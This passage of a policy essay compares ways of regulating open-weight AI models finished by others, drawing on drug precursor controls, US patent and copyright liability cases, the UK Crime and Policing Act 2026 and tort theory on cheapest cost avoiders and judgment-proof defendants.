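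Fentanyl production has changed in this way more than once. According to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*, China restricted fentanyl and its relatives as a class in 2019, and suppliers turned to exporting precursors it did not cover. After international rules banned the two main precursors, suppliers began making and shipping alternatives. Mexican trafficking groups turned the imported chemicals into fentanyl. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from the University of Virginia, adds that mislabelling, new routes and corruption help the trade adapt to enforcement.

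Regulators have increasingly responded by listing whole families of chemicals. A family listing defines the chemicals by what they have in common, so a small change to one of them no longer takes it outside the rule. In 2022 a UN resolution encouraged countries to control related chemicals together, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2023). In 2024 countries put two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants under international control, according to an INCB press kit (2025). The EU has added nine chemicals to its rules with effect from 18 September 2026, and EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, says that eight of them are linked to just four synthetic stimulants.

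The Board also keeps a voluntary watch list for chemicals outside the treaty. It includes common derivatives and other substances that people can convert into a controlled precursor "by readily applicable means", a test close to the "readily converted" test for firearms. Slides the Board presented in July 2025 show recent additions of chemicals used to make nitazenes, another group of strong synthetic opioids. The watch list gives companies and customs officers a reason to look more closely at an order, but it does not make the listed chemicals illegal.

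A compute threshold resembles a list of named chemicals, because it covers one ingredient of capability and leaves out substitutes such as better algorithms, training on another model's outputs and extra computation at run time. New York's original provision on distilled models was a small step towards listing a family. A broader version might cover any model that a small team could readily give a dangerous capability by any known method. Like family listings of chemicals, it would have the drawback of including many things nobody has misused. It would also lack a simple test for membership, because nobody can tell a model's potential capabilities from its architecture, whereas a chemist can usually tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a family.

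### How well the controls have worked

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two companies that had supplied a large share of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, drug purity, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdown. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general change in drug use or hospital practice is a less likely explanation for the fall.

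The market price was back to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to theirs within 18 months. There was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted by Shostack in *It's hard to change a market*, the success was due to a highly concentrated supply market and may be difficult to repeat where supply is less centralised.

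Cunningham and Liu studied the federal rules themselves, using hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. The rules gradually extended control to forms of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that earlier rules had left out. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, 2025) brings together Cunningham and Liu's results and later research. The table gives the California results, with the 1995 closures for comparison.

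| Measure | Change in hospital admissions | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 rule on bulk chemicals | 35% fall | Up to three years |
| 1995 closure of two suppliers | 50% fall | Nearly gone within 18 months |
| 1995 rule on tablets with ephedrine alone | 48% fall | Began to fade after six months |
| 1996 rule on ephedrine combined with other drugs | No significant change | |
| 1997 rule on pseudoephedrine products | 53% fall | Began to fade after a year |

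The two 1995 results should not count as independent successes. The closures and the new rule came within months of each other, so the studies may attribute the same fall to two different causes. The 1996 rule probably failed because large producers made little use of the products it covered.

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies of 37 measures and classed 14 of the measures as effective. Both closures of rogue suppliers, the American one in 1995 and another in Mexico in 2007, were effective, as were 5 of the 10 measures aimed at wholesalers but only 7 of the 25 aimed at shops. The others failed mostly because they covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using, they affected only small producers, or suppliers found new sources.

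Restrictions on shops often reduced the number of small laboratories without reducing drug use. *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) used the fact that states restricted cold medicines at different times to estimate the effects of the laws. It found that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no change in consumption. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham (a different Cunningham), Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the law. They found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of the drug, and suggested that production may have moved out of state.

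Much of the production moved to Mexico. In a 2023 study that Giommoni and colleagues include, Freylejer and Orr estimated that the state restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports then rose from about 60% of the market to 75–85% in areas near the border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest away. The switch to imports offset 62% to 83% of the price increase the controls would otherwise have caused.

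Something similar happened in the Czech Republic, where small local producers had dominated the market. Petruželka and Barták's *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (2020) found no reduction in arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the country tightened its rules, while organised crime became more involved. An AI rule that stopped hobbyists but not well-funded groups from finishing models could have the same result.

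The most impressive findings concern cocaine. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical that cocaine producers could substitute for one already under control. Studies linked the restriction to a doubling of the price of cocaine and a 32% fall in the share of Americans who had used it in the past year, with little recovery seven or eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that drugs whose production is harder to relocate may take longer to recover. They also want confirmation, and propose checking whether other countries that buy South American cocaine saw the same disruption, as they should have if the restriction was the cause. Until somebody runs that check, the cocaine result is a weak basis for expecting any control's effects to last seven years.

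None of the studies covers fentanyl, and the most recent measure they examined dates from 2010, before designer precursors became so common. *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* reports that national admissions fell from about 84,000 in 2005 to 55,000 in 2008, then rose to 206,000 in 2015. That study did not test precursor laws, but the increase shows that the controls did not prevent a much larger problem later. The research also evaluates each law as a whole, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from identity checks, records, inspections or the fear of prison. An AI regulator that wanted to copy only the effective measures would have to guess which ones they were.

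### What a published model lacks

Precursor controls depend on three features of the chemical trade: the seller can identify the buyer, the chemicals run out as people use them, and the buyer has to return to buy more. An open-weight release with anonymous downloads has none of these features.

The easiest measure to add would be an identity check, which the developer could require before anyone downloads the model. But the resulting records would be less useful than a chemical seller's, because a customer who resells a chemical no longer has it. Someone who downloads a model can give away a thousand copies and keep the original, and the developer's records would name only that person.

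The lack of repeated sales matters more. A drug maker who needs a new delivery every month gives the seller many chances to notice something odd and the police time to act on a report. A user needs to obtain the weights and script only once. If the developer becomes suspicious the following week, it can only refuse to supply a newer version.

Even a temporary interruption in the supply of a precursor chemical can reduce harm, because drug makers use up their stocks. When the government closed the two suppliers in 1995, methamphetamine makers could not immediately replace what they had used. If a developer took down its model, anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

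### Hosting sites and suppliers of computing power

Since the developer is a poor match for a chemical seller, a regulator might look to the companies between the developer and the user.

| Feature of the chemical trade | Hosting site | Supplier of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable buyer | Only if it requires verified accounts | Usually, because the customer pays |
| Repeated sale | Only for new versions | Yes, for as long as the training lasts |
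| Stock that runs out | No | Yes, each hour of computing is used once |

A hosting site is similar to an online marketplace where other people advertise chemicals. The Board's 2023 report has a chapter on the role of internet companies, and in 2024 it began efforts to monitor online markets for suspicious advertisements. Removing an advertisement can prevent many future sales, because the seller still has to find customers and ship the goods, whereas removing a model prevents downloads from only one site. A hosting site could do more good before publication, by asking the developer of a model close to a threshold whether it had tested the model with its completion tools. It could also check the identity of anyone downloading a specialised dataset or training environment, though approved users could still pass the files on.

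Suppliers of computing power fit the model better. The script in the EU version of the invented example would occupy 1,000 rented chips for two months. The supplier has a paying customer, and it can stop the work partway through if it learns something worrying. A first-time customer who suddenly orders $3.5 million of computing might well count as an extraordinary order, at least for a small supplier.

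But the supplier sees only the new operations. It would count 2 × 10^24, far below 10^25, and would not know that the customer had started with a model that already had 9 × 10^24. A useful rule would have to make customers name the model they were training, or set a much lower reporting threshold, perhaps 10^24. Customers could lie about the model, as buyers can about the intended use of a chemical, but a false statement would be easier for prosecutors to prove than a dangerous purpose.

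When a small amount of training can add a dangerous capability, a supplier can't identify the run by its size. A $16,000 run that adds 0.1% to the original compute looks like any of thousands of ordinary jobs. To recognise it, the supplier would have to inspect the customer's data and code. Many customers would refuse for good commercial reasons, and a hospital training a model on patient records might have no legal right to agree. The supplier could still keep identity records for investigators to use after an attack.

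Some users would avoid these controls by using their own chips or renting from a country with weaker rules, much as methamphetamine production moved to Mexico. The 1995 closures worked because two companies supplied so much of the market. Many companies can rent out 1,000 chips, but far fewer can provide the roughly 10,000 that the US version of the example would need for the same two months. Supplier reporting is therefore more promising for very large training runs than for small ones.

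It also matters whether the user publishes the finished weights. If every attacker has to finish the model privately, each has to buy computing power, and each purchase is another chance to catch someone. Once one user publishes the weights, everyone else can skip the training. A precursor rule that stops half the deliveries to drug makers may substantially reduce the supply of a drug, but a rule that stops half the people trying to finish a model achieves little if one of the others puts it online.

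## Rules that turn on purpose: patent kits, copying tools and abusive image generators

A chemical seller can commit a crime because of what it had reason to believe about a buyer. American patent and copyright law, and a new UK offence covering AI models that generate child sexual abuse images, depend more on how the supplier intended its product to be used. Purpose tests don't make a developer liable for an ordinary open-weight release, even if it knows that some users will misuse the model. They work less well against a developer that plans for others to finish its model but avoids saying so. Courts can infer purpose from a product's design and marketing, but in March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited how it can be proved in copyright cases.

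### A shrimp machine in three boxes

Laitram owned two patents on machines for removing the veins from shrimp. The U.S. Supreme Court called one of the machines a "slitter". It used water pressure and gravity to push the shrimp down a slope and expose the veins. The patents barred a rival, Deepsouth, from selling its own machines in the United States, so Deepsouth looked for customers abroad.

According to the law firm Baker Donelson (2017), Deepsouth made all the parts in the United States and shipped them in three separate boxes. The buyer could put the machine together in less than an hour. Patently-O's *Exporting Patents* (2022) quotes a letter in which Deepsouth told a Brazilian customer that it could build the entire machine in the United States except for two parts, which somebody had to assemble in Brazil.

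The Fifth Circuit ruled for Laitram because a company could otherwise escape a patent by leaving out one important screw. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *Deepsouth Packing Co., Inc. v. Laitram Corp* (1972). The Patent Act prohibited making a patented invention in the United States, and the majority held that a patent on a combination of parts covers only the working whole. Deepsouth had made only the parts, so its reasons for stopping there didn't matter.

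The Act already made it unlawful to help someone else infringe a patent, but Laitram couldn't rely on that rule either. An American patent has no force in Brazil, so the Brazilian customer did not infringe Laitram's patent by assembling the machine there. Without an infringement, Deepsouth could not be liable for contributing to one.

The invented example has the same problem under the EU's rules. The user probably breaks no duty, so a rule against helping others evade their duties would not cover the developer, even if it clearly planned the result.

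### How Congress closed the gap

In 1984 Congress added section 271(f) to the Patent Act. It covers a company that ships parts from the United States in either of two situations:

- The company supplies "all or a substantial portion of the components" of a patented invention in a way that actively induces someone to combine them abroad. This wording appears in OpenJurist's *35 USC 271*.
- The company supplies even one component, if it was specially made or adapted for the invention and has no substantial lawful use. The company must know this and intend that someone will combine the component abroad, according to the text in *Component Exports Under 35 U.S.C. §271(f)*.

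In both cases, the combination must be one that would infringe the patent if it happened in the United States. Congress made the supplier liable even if the foreign customer breaks no law. An AI statute could likewise make a developer responsible for a model finished by a user, if finishing the model itself would have triggered duties for the developer. That would fill the gap in the EU example without imposing a frontier developer's duties on the user.

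The developer in the example fits the provision on a "substantial portion" quite well, because it supplies the weights, the data and the script, and the user adds only computing power. The instructions are evidence of inducement, since they explain how to do the run and how much compute it will add.

A developer that publishes only its weights would be safer. In *Life Technologies v. Promega* (2017), the Supreme Court held that supplying a single component, in that case an enzyme for a DNA testing kit, can't meet the "substantial portion" test, as the law firm Finnegan explains. The Court counted components rather than measuring their importance. This would work badly for AI models, because a developer can merge or split files without changing what the user receives.

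### The staple-article defence

In the United States, section 271(c) covers sellers of components for patented inventions. The text in govinfo's *Infringement of patent* makes a seller liable if it knows that the component is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. The provision does not cover a "staple article" with a substantial lawful use, so a company can sell ordinary screws to a customer even if it knows that the customer will use them in an infringing machine.

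However, section 271(b) separately makes anyone who "actively induces" infringement liable, even if what they sell is a staple article. The screw maker could therefore lose its protection by advertising the screws as ideal for building a copy of Laitram's machine.

Most general-purpose model weights would count as staple articles, and so would training software that works on many models. A script written for one model is less likely to count. The developer in the example could reply that the script also works on smaller models, which stay far below any threshold, and that it has run the script on them itself. This would be a good defence if researchers regularly used the script that way, but a poor one if the developer's own trial were the only such use.

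This approach separates the parts of a release more sensibly than the gun-kit rule, under which a jig sold with an unfinished receiver changes the receiver's status. A specially made script doesn't change the status of the weights it comes with, so the developer can withdraw the script and keep publishing the weights.

### Windows and the blueprint

In *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether software sent abroad for copying is a "component" under section 271(f). AT&T had a patent on a way for computers to process recorded speech, and a computer running Windows could infringe it. Microsoft sent Windows on master disks or electronically to foreign computer makers, who made their own copies and installed those on the computers they sold.

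The Court ruled for Microsoft. It treated software in the abstract as like a blueprint, which explains how to build something but isn't one of the parts. Only a physical copy could be a component, and Microsoft hadn't supplied the installed copies from the United States, because the foreign manufacturers had made them. The majority recognised that this might leave a loophole, because copying software is easy, but thought Congress should decide whether to close it.

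Justice Stevens disagreed. He thought software was more like the roll that makes a player piano produce music than like sheet music, which only tells a pianist what to play.

His comparison suits a training script, which makes a computer carry out the training, but the written instructions are closer to sheet music. Under the majority's reasoning, however, a law against supplying "components" might not cover either the script or the weights, since the developer uploads one set of files and users' computers make all the later copies. Lawmakers can avoid this by expressly covering electronic files and the act of making them available for download. Any such law would still have to allow for the free-speech protection that American courts give to some code.

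### Video recorders and file-sharing software

The Copyright Act doesn't say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so the courts developed two rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) summarises. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. A music venue, for example, can be liable for what its performers play. An open-weight developer usually can't be vicariously liable, because it has no way to supervise people who have downloaded its model. Contributory liability applies to someone who intentionally encourages or assists infringement, which is closer to what the publisher of a completion tool does.

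In *Sony* (1984), film and television companies sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. People could use it to copy programmes illegally for sale, but they could also record a programme to watch later, which the Supreme Court held was lawful. The Court borrowed the staple-article principle from patent law and ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses.

In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed software that let people share files directly with each other. It had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to copy music and films. The Court held that a jury could find the companies liable because they had encouraged infringement. They had advertised to former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service known for illegal copying. They had also declined to filter out copyrighted files, and their revenue grew as people used the software more.

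Together the two cases protect an ordinary open-weight release but not a developer that promotes misuse. Publishing a capable image model is like selling a Betamax, but advertising it to former users of an image generator that was shut down for producing illegal pictures would be more like *Grokster*.

### The current test after *Cox*

Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to share copyrighted works. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but ended service for only 32 subscribers for infringement. In the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Music companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

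The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) rejected the verdict unanimously. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
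2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses.

A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe, keeps serving customers after repeated notices, or fails to take steps to stop them. Cox had not promoted infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

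Lower courts had often required only knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) concludes that the majority seems to have rejected that standard. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) notes that the two remaining routes to liability closely follow patent law's rules on inducement and specially made components.

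Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other grounds for liability, including aiding and abetting. She argued that courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, the law can treat them as having intended the shooting, whatever they hoped. She also objected that under the majority's rule, an internet provider could, without liability, sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another company had cut him off for piracy.

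Even on her approach, Cox didn't know enough to be liable. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be anyone in a household or a student residence. She relied partly on *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which Mexico accused American gun makers of helping drug cartels get guns. The Court accepted that the makers knew some dealers broke the law, but rejected the claim because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales or shown that the makers had tried to help them succeed.

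The developer in the invented example would benefit from both opinions, because it doesn't know who will run the script, let alone who will attack a hospital. Justice Sotomayor's approach would matter more if the user had written to the developer for help and described the planned attack. In that case I think her rule is clearly better, because a supplier that knowingly helps a particular attacker shouldn't escape liability just because its product has other uses.

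The instructions are the developer's main weakness. Under *Grokster*, instructing people how to infringe is a form of encouragement. If a law made it wrong to carry a model over a threshold without meeting the required duties, instructions for crossing the threshold would be relevant evidence. The developer could protect itself simply by adding that whoever finishes the model may have to notify a regulator. The Court counted Cox's warnings in Cox's favour, although the music companies argued that Cox had made little effort to enforce them.

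*Cox* applies to copyright, so it doesn't decide whether a developer owes the hospital damages under ordinary tort law. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to pursue copyright claims against AI companies over their users' conduct. Congress could change the test by amending the Copyright Act.

The case also shows how legal safe harbours, which protect companies that follow certain steps, can lose their effect. A 1998 law shields internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded that this protection would do nothing for internet providers under the rule the Court has now adopted, because they would not be liable for merely serving known infringers. Similarly, a law that protects AI developers from lawsuits if they test their finished models will encourage testing only if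 releasing untested models carries a real risk of liability.

### The UK offence for abusive image generators

It is already a crime in the UK to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including images made with AI, but the models used to make them were not themselves illegal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

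The offence is not yet in force. The bill received Royal Assent and became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but the official text still marks section 72 as "prospective".

A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. This avoids the difficulty in *Microsoft*, because a prosecutor doesn't have to show that model weights are a physical component. The words "facilitating the creation of" also seem broad enough to cover a dataset or script designed to make an ordinary model produce these images. Someone who published such a tool could then commit the offence without supplying a model.

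The offence doesn't cover an ordinary general-purpose image model, because its developer didn't make it to produce abuse images. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model for that purpose commits the offence, and so does anyone who knowingly passes on the adapted version. The offence also covers private possession, so a user can't avoid it by keeping the model at home, although they can avoid the EU's duties for providers that way.

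A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May, goes further and says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It describes the targets as offenders who optimise existing models for this purpose. This fairly describes how the law treats ordinary developers, but the statute does not give them a general exemption. A company that trained a model from scratch to produce abuse images would plainly have made it for that use.

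Under the Act, people charged with possession have a defence if they can show that somebody sent them the model without being asked and that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Those charged with possessing or supplying a model also have a defence if they can show that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Other defences cover criminal investigations and the work of the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A hosting site isn't guilty if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removed the material once it found out.

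Safety testing needs separate permission, and the factsheet says ministers will be able to let suitable organisations possess these models to test what they can do. But a realistic test of an ordinary model might require evaluators to fine-tune it as an offender would, which is itself a form of adapting. The permission will need to cover that work if developers are to learn before release how easily others could misuse their models.

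The Act also creates an offence, with a different test of purpose, for tools that make fake intimate images of people (often called nudification tools).

| | Child sexual abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Test of purpose | The thing was made or adapted for this use | A reasonable person would consider it made, adapted or supplied for this use |
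| Defence most relevant to suppliers | Did not know or have cause to suspect what it was | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not yet in force | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a court must consider all the circumstances when deciding what a reasonable person would think, so a developer can't escape liability just by labelling a nudification tool "for research". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

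To use the "all reasonable steps" defence, an open-weight developer would have to take most of those steps before release, such as filtering the training data and testing whether simple fine-tuning defeats the safeguards. But the developer needs the defence only if a reasonable person would think it had supplied the model for the purpose of making abusive images. That is unlikely for a general image model with no special tools or advertising.

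The Take It Down Act of 2025, a US federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It holds the person who publishes an image responsible but does not settle who is responsible for the model that produced it.

### Proving purpose without a confession

Purpose tests are good for researchers. *Deep Ignorance* could release its models, data and code without anyone having to work out what every user might do with them. A small change in compute also wouldn't alter the researchers' legal position, as it can under a numerical threshold.

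Rules that depend on purpose are hard to enforce against a careful developer, because it leaves no evidence like the letter to a Brazilian customer. It can give an innocent reason for stopping early and describe the script as a contribution to research, and both explanations may be true. Prosecutors could search the company's emails, but a company with good lawyers may have avoided discussing the threshold in writing.

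Courts can sometimes get around this by inferring purpose from a product's design or marketing. Design can be enough if the product has no substantial lawful use, which is why copyright law treats tailoring a service to infringement as proof of intent. Marketing can show the purpose of a product that has lawful uses. In a 1911 copyright case about films, the Supreme Court relied on the fact that the defendant had advertised the infringing use as well as expected it. The name of the "Buy Build Shoot" gun kit was useful evidence for the same reason.

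Several weaker facts can also be evidence of purpose when taken together. In *Grokster*, the lack of filters and the reliance on heavy use supported the evidence from advertising, though the Court said that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough alone. For an AI developer, a court might consider whether the developer chose the script's length to end just above the threshold, whether it could easily have afforded the final run, and whether it earned money by hosting finished versions. This evidence is more useful under a reasonable-person test like the one for nudification tools, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the developer privately intended.

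Purpose is easier to judge for some capabilities than for others. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to build a generator of child sexual abuse images, so a model designed for that is strong evidence of wrongdoing. A model trained to break into computer networks might be meant for criminals or for a hospital's security staff. The data and the script could be identical, and a ban on making models "for hacking" would also apply to the defenders.

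Purpose tests also don't cover accidents. If a developer publishes a script to improve a model's programming ability, and the finished model turns out to be very good at attacking networks, the developer would not be responsible because they had no bad purpose. The test also would not have required anyone to evaluate the finished model before people started using it.

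## The same release under each rule

In the invented example, a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, along with a script for further training, and a stranger runs the script and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the EU's one-third test, probably nobody would owe a developer's duties for the result, and SB 1047 would have left the same gap in the US version. Older rules borrowed from product liability or gun law would be more likely to make the developer responsible. Every rule also wrongly includes some releases and wrongly excludes others.

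Only the EU test and the tort rule on participation apply to AI models today. The table treats the others as if a legislature had adapted them to AI.

| Rule | Who answers in the example | What triggers it | What must be proved | Wrongly catches | Wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third share | Probably nobody | A published modification that uses over a third of the original compute | How much compute each party used | Large but harmless retraining | Cheap dangerous changes, and models kept for private use |
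| SB 1047 derivatives | Nobody, because the released model is below the threshold | Release of a model already above the threshold | The original developer's lack of reasonable care | Careful developers unsure what reasonable care requires | Any model released just below the threshold |
| Substantial participation | The developer, if the finished model is defective | Harm from the finished model | The developer's part in the design, a defect and causation | Suppliers that work closely with customers on safety | Dangerous models with no provable defect |
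| Readily converted, with tools counted | The developer, if a $3.5 million run counts as easy | Release of a model that others can easily finish | The time, skill and money needed to finish it | Research near the threshold, shared with full code and data | Costly runs that a company could afford |
| Listing with reasonable cause | The developer for record-keeping, probably nobody for the crime | Supply of a listed item, or reason to suspect the recipient | What the supplier knew about a particular recipient | Honest users, who must identify themselves | Anonymous downloads and later copies |
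| Purpose | The developer, if it meant others to finish the model | Design or promotion for a forbidden use | Intent, usually from design and marketing | Security tools that resemble attack tools | Careless developers and discreet ones |

In the capability variant, suppose the script uses only 0.1% of the original compute, costs about $16,000 to run and teaches the model to break into well-defended networks. The user's compute is then far below one third of the original, so the Commission would have to argue that the change was significant for some other reason. SB 1047 would have handled cheap changes better, because it kept the original developer responsible for them, but only if the original model was already covered. Under the kit rule, the developer is now clearly responsible. The tort claim also becomes stronger if trials on a smaller model showed a large improvement in hacking. A chemical-style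 list works badly, because the regulator would have to know that the model belonged on it before anyone had run the script. A bad purpose is hard to prove, since a hospital's own security staff might want the same model.

Williams and colleagues sketch a test for regulating modifiers that has the same weakness as SB 1047. It applies only to people who modify an already regulated model, because Williams and colleagues want to support existing rules without extending them to more models. Of those people, it covers anyone who knowingly makes a significant change to the safeguards or has other reasons to believe that a modification could create an unacceptable risk. Using a lot of compute could be one such reason, and they suggest that the cutoff might start at 10% of the threshold for upstream developers. In the example, the cutoff is 10^24 operations and the script uses twice as much, but the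 test still doesn't cover the user because the model was below the threshold on release.

### Four versions of the release

If the developer publishes only the weights, the user has to choose the data, write the code and decide how long to train. The developer has no part in designing the finished model, and releasing weights with many ordinary uses is weak evidence of a bad purpose. The kit rule could still apply if a small team could easily finish the model without help, but that is unlikely when the run costs $3.5 million. The user now looks much more like a second developer, but still has no obligations under the one-third test because the amount of compute hasn't changed.

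Adding a general training library makes little difference under product liability or patent law, because the user could have downloaded one elsewhere. Product liability would treat it like a standard part, and patent law like an ordinary screw. Gun law is stricter, because ATF may consider any tools the seller makes available, even common ones. An AI rule should instead compare the time, skill and money a user needs with and without the developer's tools. The result should change if the developer adds a dataset that saves a year of specialist work, but not for a library that saves an afternoon.

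The tested script and its instructions are the main evidence against the developer under the rules on participation, kits and purpose, but they make no difference under the two rules that count compute. If lawmakers make successful trials the trigger for responsibility, though, developers will be safest publishing untested scripts.

In the last version, the developer publishes only the weights, and six months later a stranger publishes a script that finishes the model. The developer is not responsible under any rule that depends on participation or purpose. But a regulator that reapplied the gun rule's eight factors at each download could find that the model had become "readily" convertible, even though the developer had done nothing new. If the original model was covered, SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible, but only for taking reasonable care.

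The script's author is a better candidate, because that person designed the training and is well placed to test the result. But somebody who only writes a script has not modified a model or performed a large training run, so neither the EU test nor the American operation counts apply to them. Among these examples, the only AI law that clearly covers script authors is the UK offence for abusive image generators, which applies if they make a tool to facilitate the creation of such images.

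### Avoiding a threshold lawfully

A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations breaks no rule. If it trains a smaller, less dangerous model to avoid the cost of compliance, the threshold has worked as lawmakers intended. Avoidance is a problem when the same capability still reaches the public without the tests.

A company might do this by giving the last step to another company it controls. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune a model on data the parent is not allowed to use. They suggest holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work. This rule would also cover a developer that secretly pays a stranger to publish its script, but it would not help when the developer and the user have no connection.

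When users are strangers to the developer, a legislature could count a published run as if the developer had performed it. The developer's total in the example would then be 1.1 × 10^25. But the developer could set the script to stop after 9 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24, and leave users to change one setting. Regulators could look at what the script does after obvious changes, but almost any training script can run for longer, so this approach would soon cover ordinary software. A ban on deliberate avoidance, like the one on splitting chemical deliveries, would work only if prosecutors could prove why the developer chose that stopping point.

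The EU could close most of its gap with a lighter duty on models released with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Their developers would have to test them together with any completion tools they shipped. Developers could not gain much by stopping below the lower figure, because whoever then finished and published the model in one step would use more than a third of the original compute and take on the full duties. Repeated small modifications and private use would still escape, and the 30% margin of error would make both figures imprecise.

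### Where the older cases stop fitting

The older rules mostly assume that somebody sells a limited number of objects, so a rule that stops most sales prevents most of the harm. But a single user who finishes a model can publish it for everybody. A rule that applies only to modifiers therefore has to work almost perfectly, which is a good reason to put some duties on whoever releases the original model.

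A sale also brings in money that can cover liability. The Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard teaching guide, explains that strict liability can work as a kind of insurance. If a product injures one buyer in a thousand, the manufacturer raises the price and each buyer pays a thousandth of the loss. A free model has no price to raise, so its developer would have to pay from other income, which Meta could do more easily than a university group.

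The hardest difference to deal with is that models are generally useful. Rules as strict as gun law would burden everyone who uses a model just below a threshold in order to reach the few who carry it over. Far fewer people need a script that takes one particular model over the threshold, so strict rules are easier to justify for specialised completion tools than for model weights.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

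Because the comparisons are imperfect, lawmakers also need to ask what each party could do about the danger and how much it would cost. The American legal scholars Calabresi and Hirschoff argued in 1972 that strict liability should fall on the party able to avoid the cost most cheaply. In an example from the Berkman Klein Center's guide, a victim could prevent a $10 loss by spending $2, while the defendant would have to spend $9, so it is better for the victim to spend the $2.

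The hospital could keep its software up to date, but it can't know which flaws a new model will find, and thousands of other organisations would have to take the same precautions. That leaves the developer and the user. Suppose a thorough test costs $100,000. In the capability variant, the developer could run the cheap script and test the result for about $116,000. If 50 users each tested their own copy, they would spend $5 million to learn much the same thing, so it is cheaper for the developer to test.

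In the compute version, the developer would first have to spend $3.5 million on the full run. That is cheaper than separate tests only if at least 36 people finish the model. If one user finishes it and shares the result, that user could do the test for $100,000, but may not be willing to. A developer that doesn't want to pay for the run can also leave out the script at almost no cost.

The developer has no such advantage when a user invents a new training method, because it would have to guess which of many possible modifications someone might try. The Harvard guide notes that companies may avoid new technology altogether if they have to pay for every harm, foreseeable or not. This is a strong objection to making open-weight developers liable for all later versions, but a weak one to making them test a run they designed themselves.

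*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that companies providing access to models may be the cheapest avoiders, because they can watch for suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of use. This is convincing for a model that runs on its developer's servers. When users run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody can monitor them this way. If they rent chips to finish the model, the chip supplier comes closest to being able to.

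### When the user cannot pay

The hospital might win its case against the user and still recover nothing, because the user may be unable to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that being unable to pay in full also makes accidents more likely. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have, so they have too little reason to be careful or to avoid the risky activity.

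Suppose an untested model has a 2% chance of leading to a $20 million attack, and a $100,000 test reduces the chance to 1%. The test is worthwhile because it prevents $200,000 of expected harm. But a company with only $8 million in assets would skip it under strict liability, since the test would reduce its expected payments by only $80,000. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing if it takes proper care, so testing would save it $160,000 in expected payments, and it would pay for the test. Shavell therefore concludes that the problem is milder under negligence. A hobbyist with $50,000 would skip the test under either rule, because it could save them at most $1,000.

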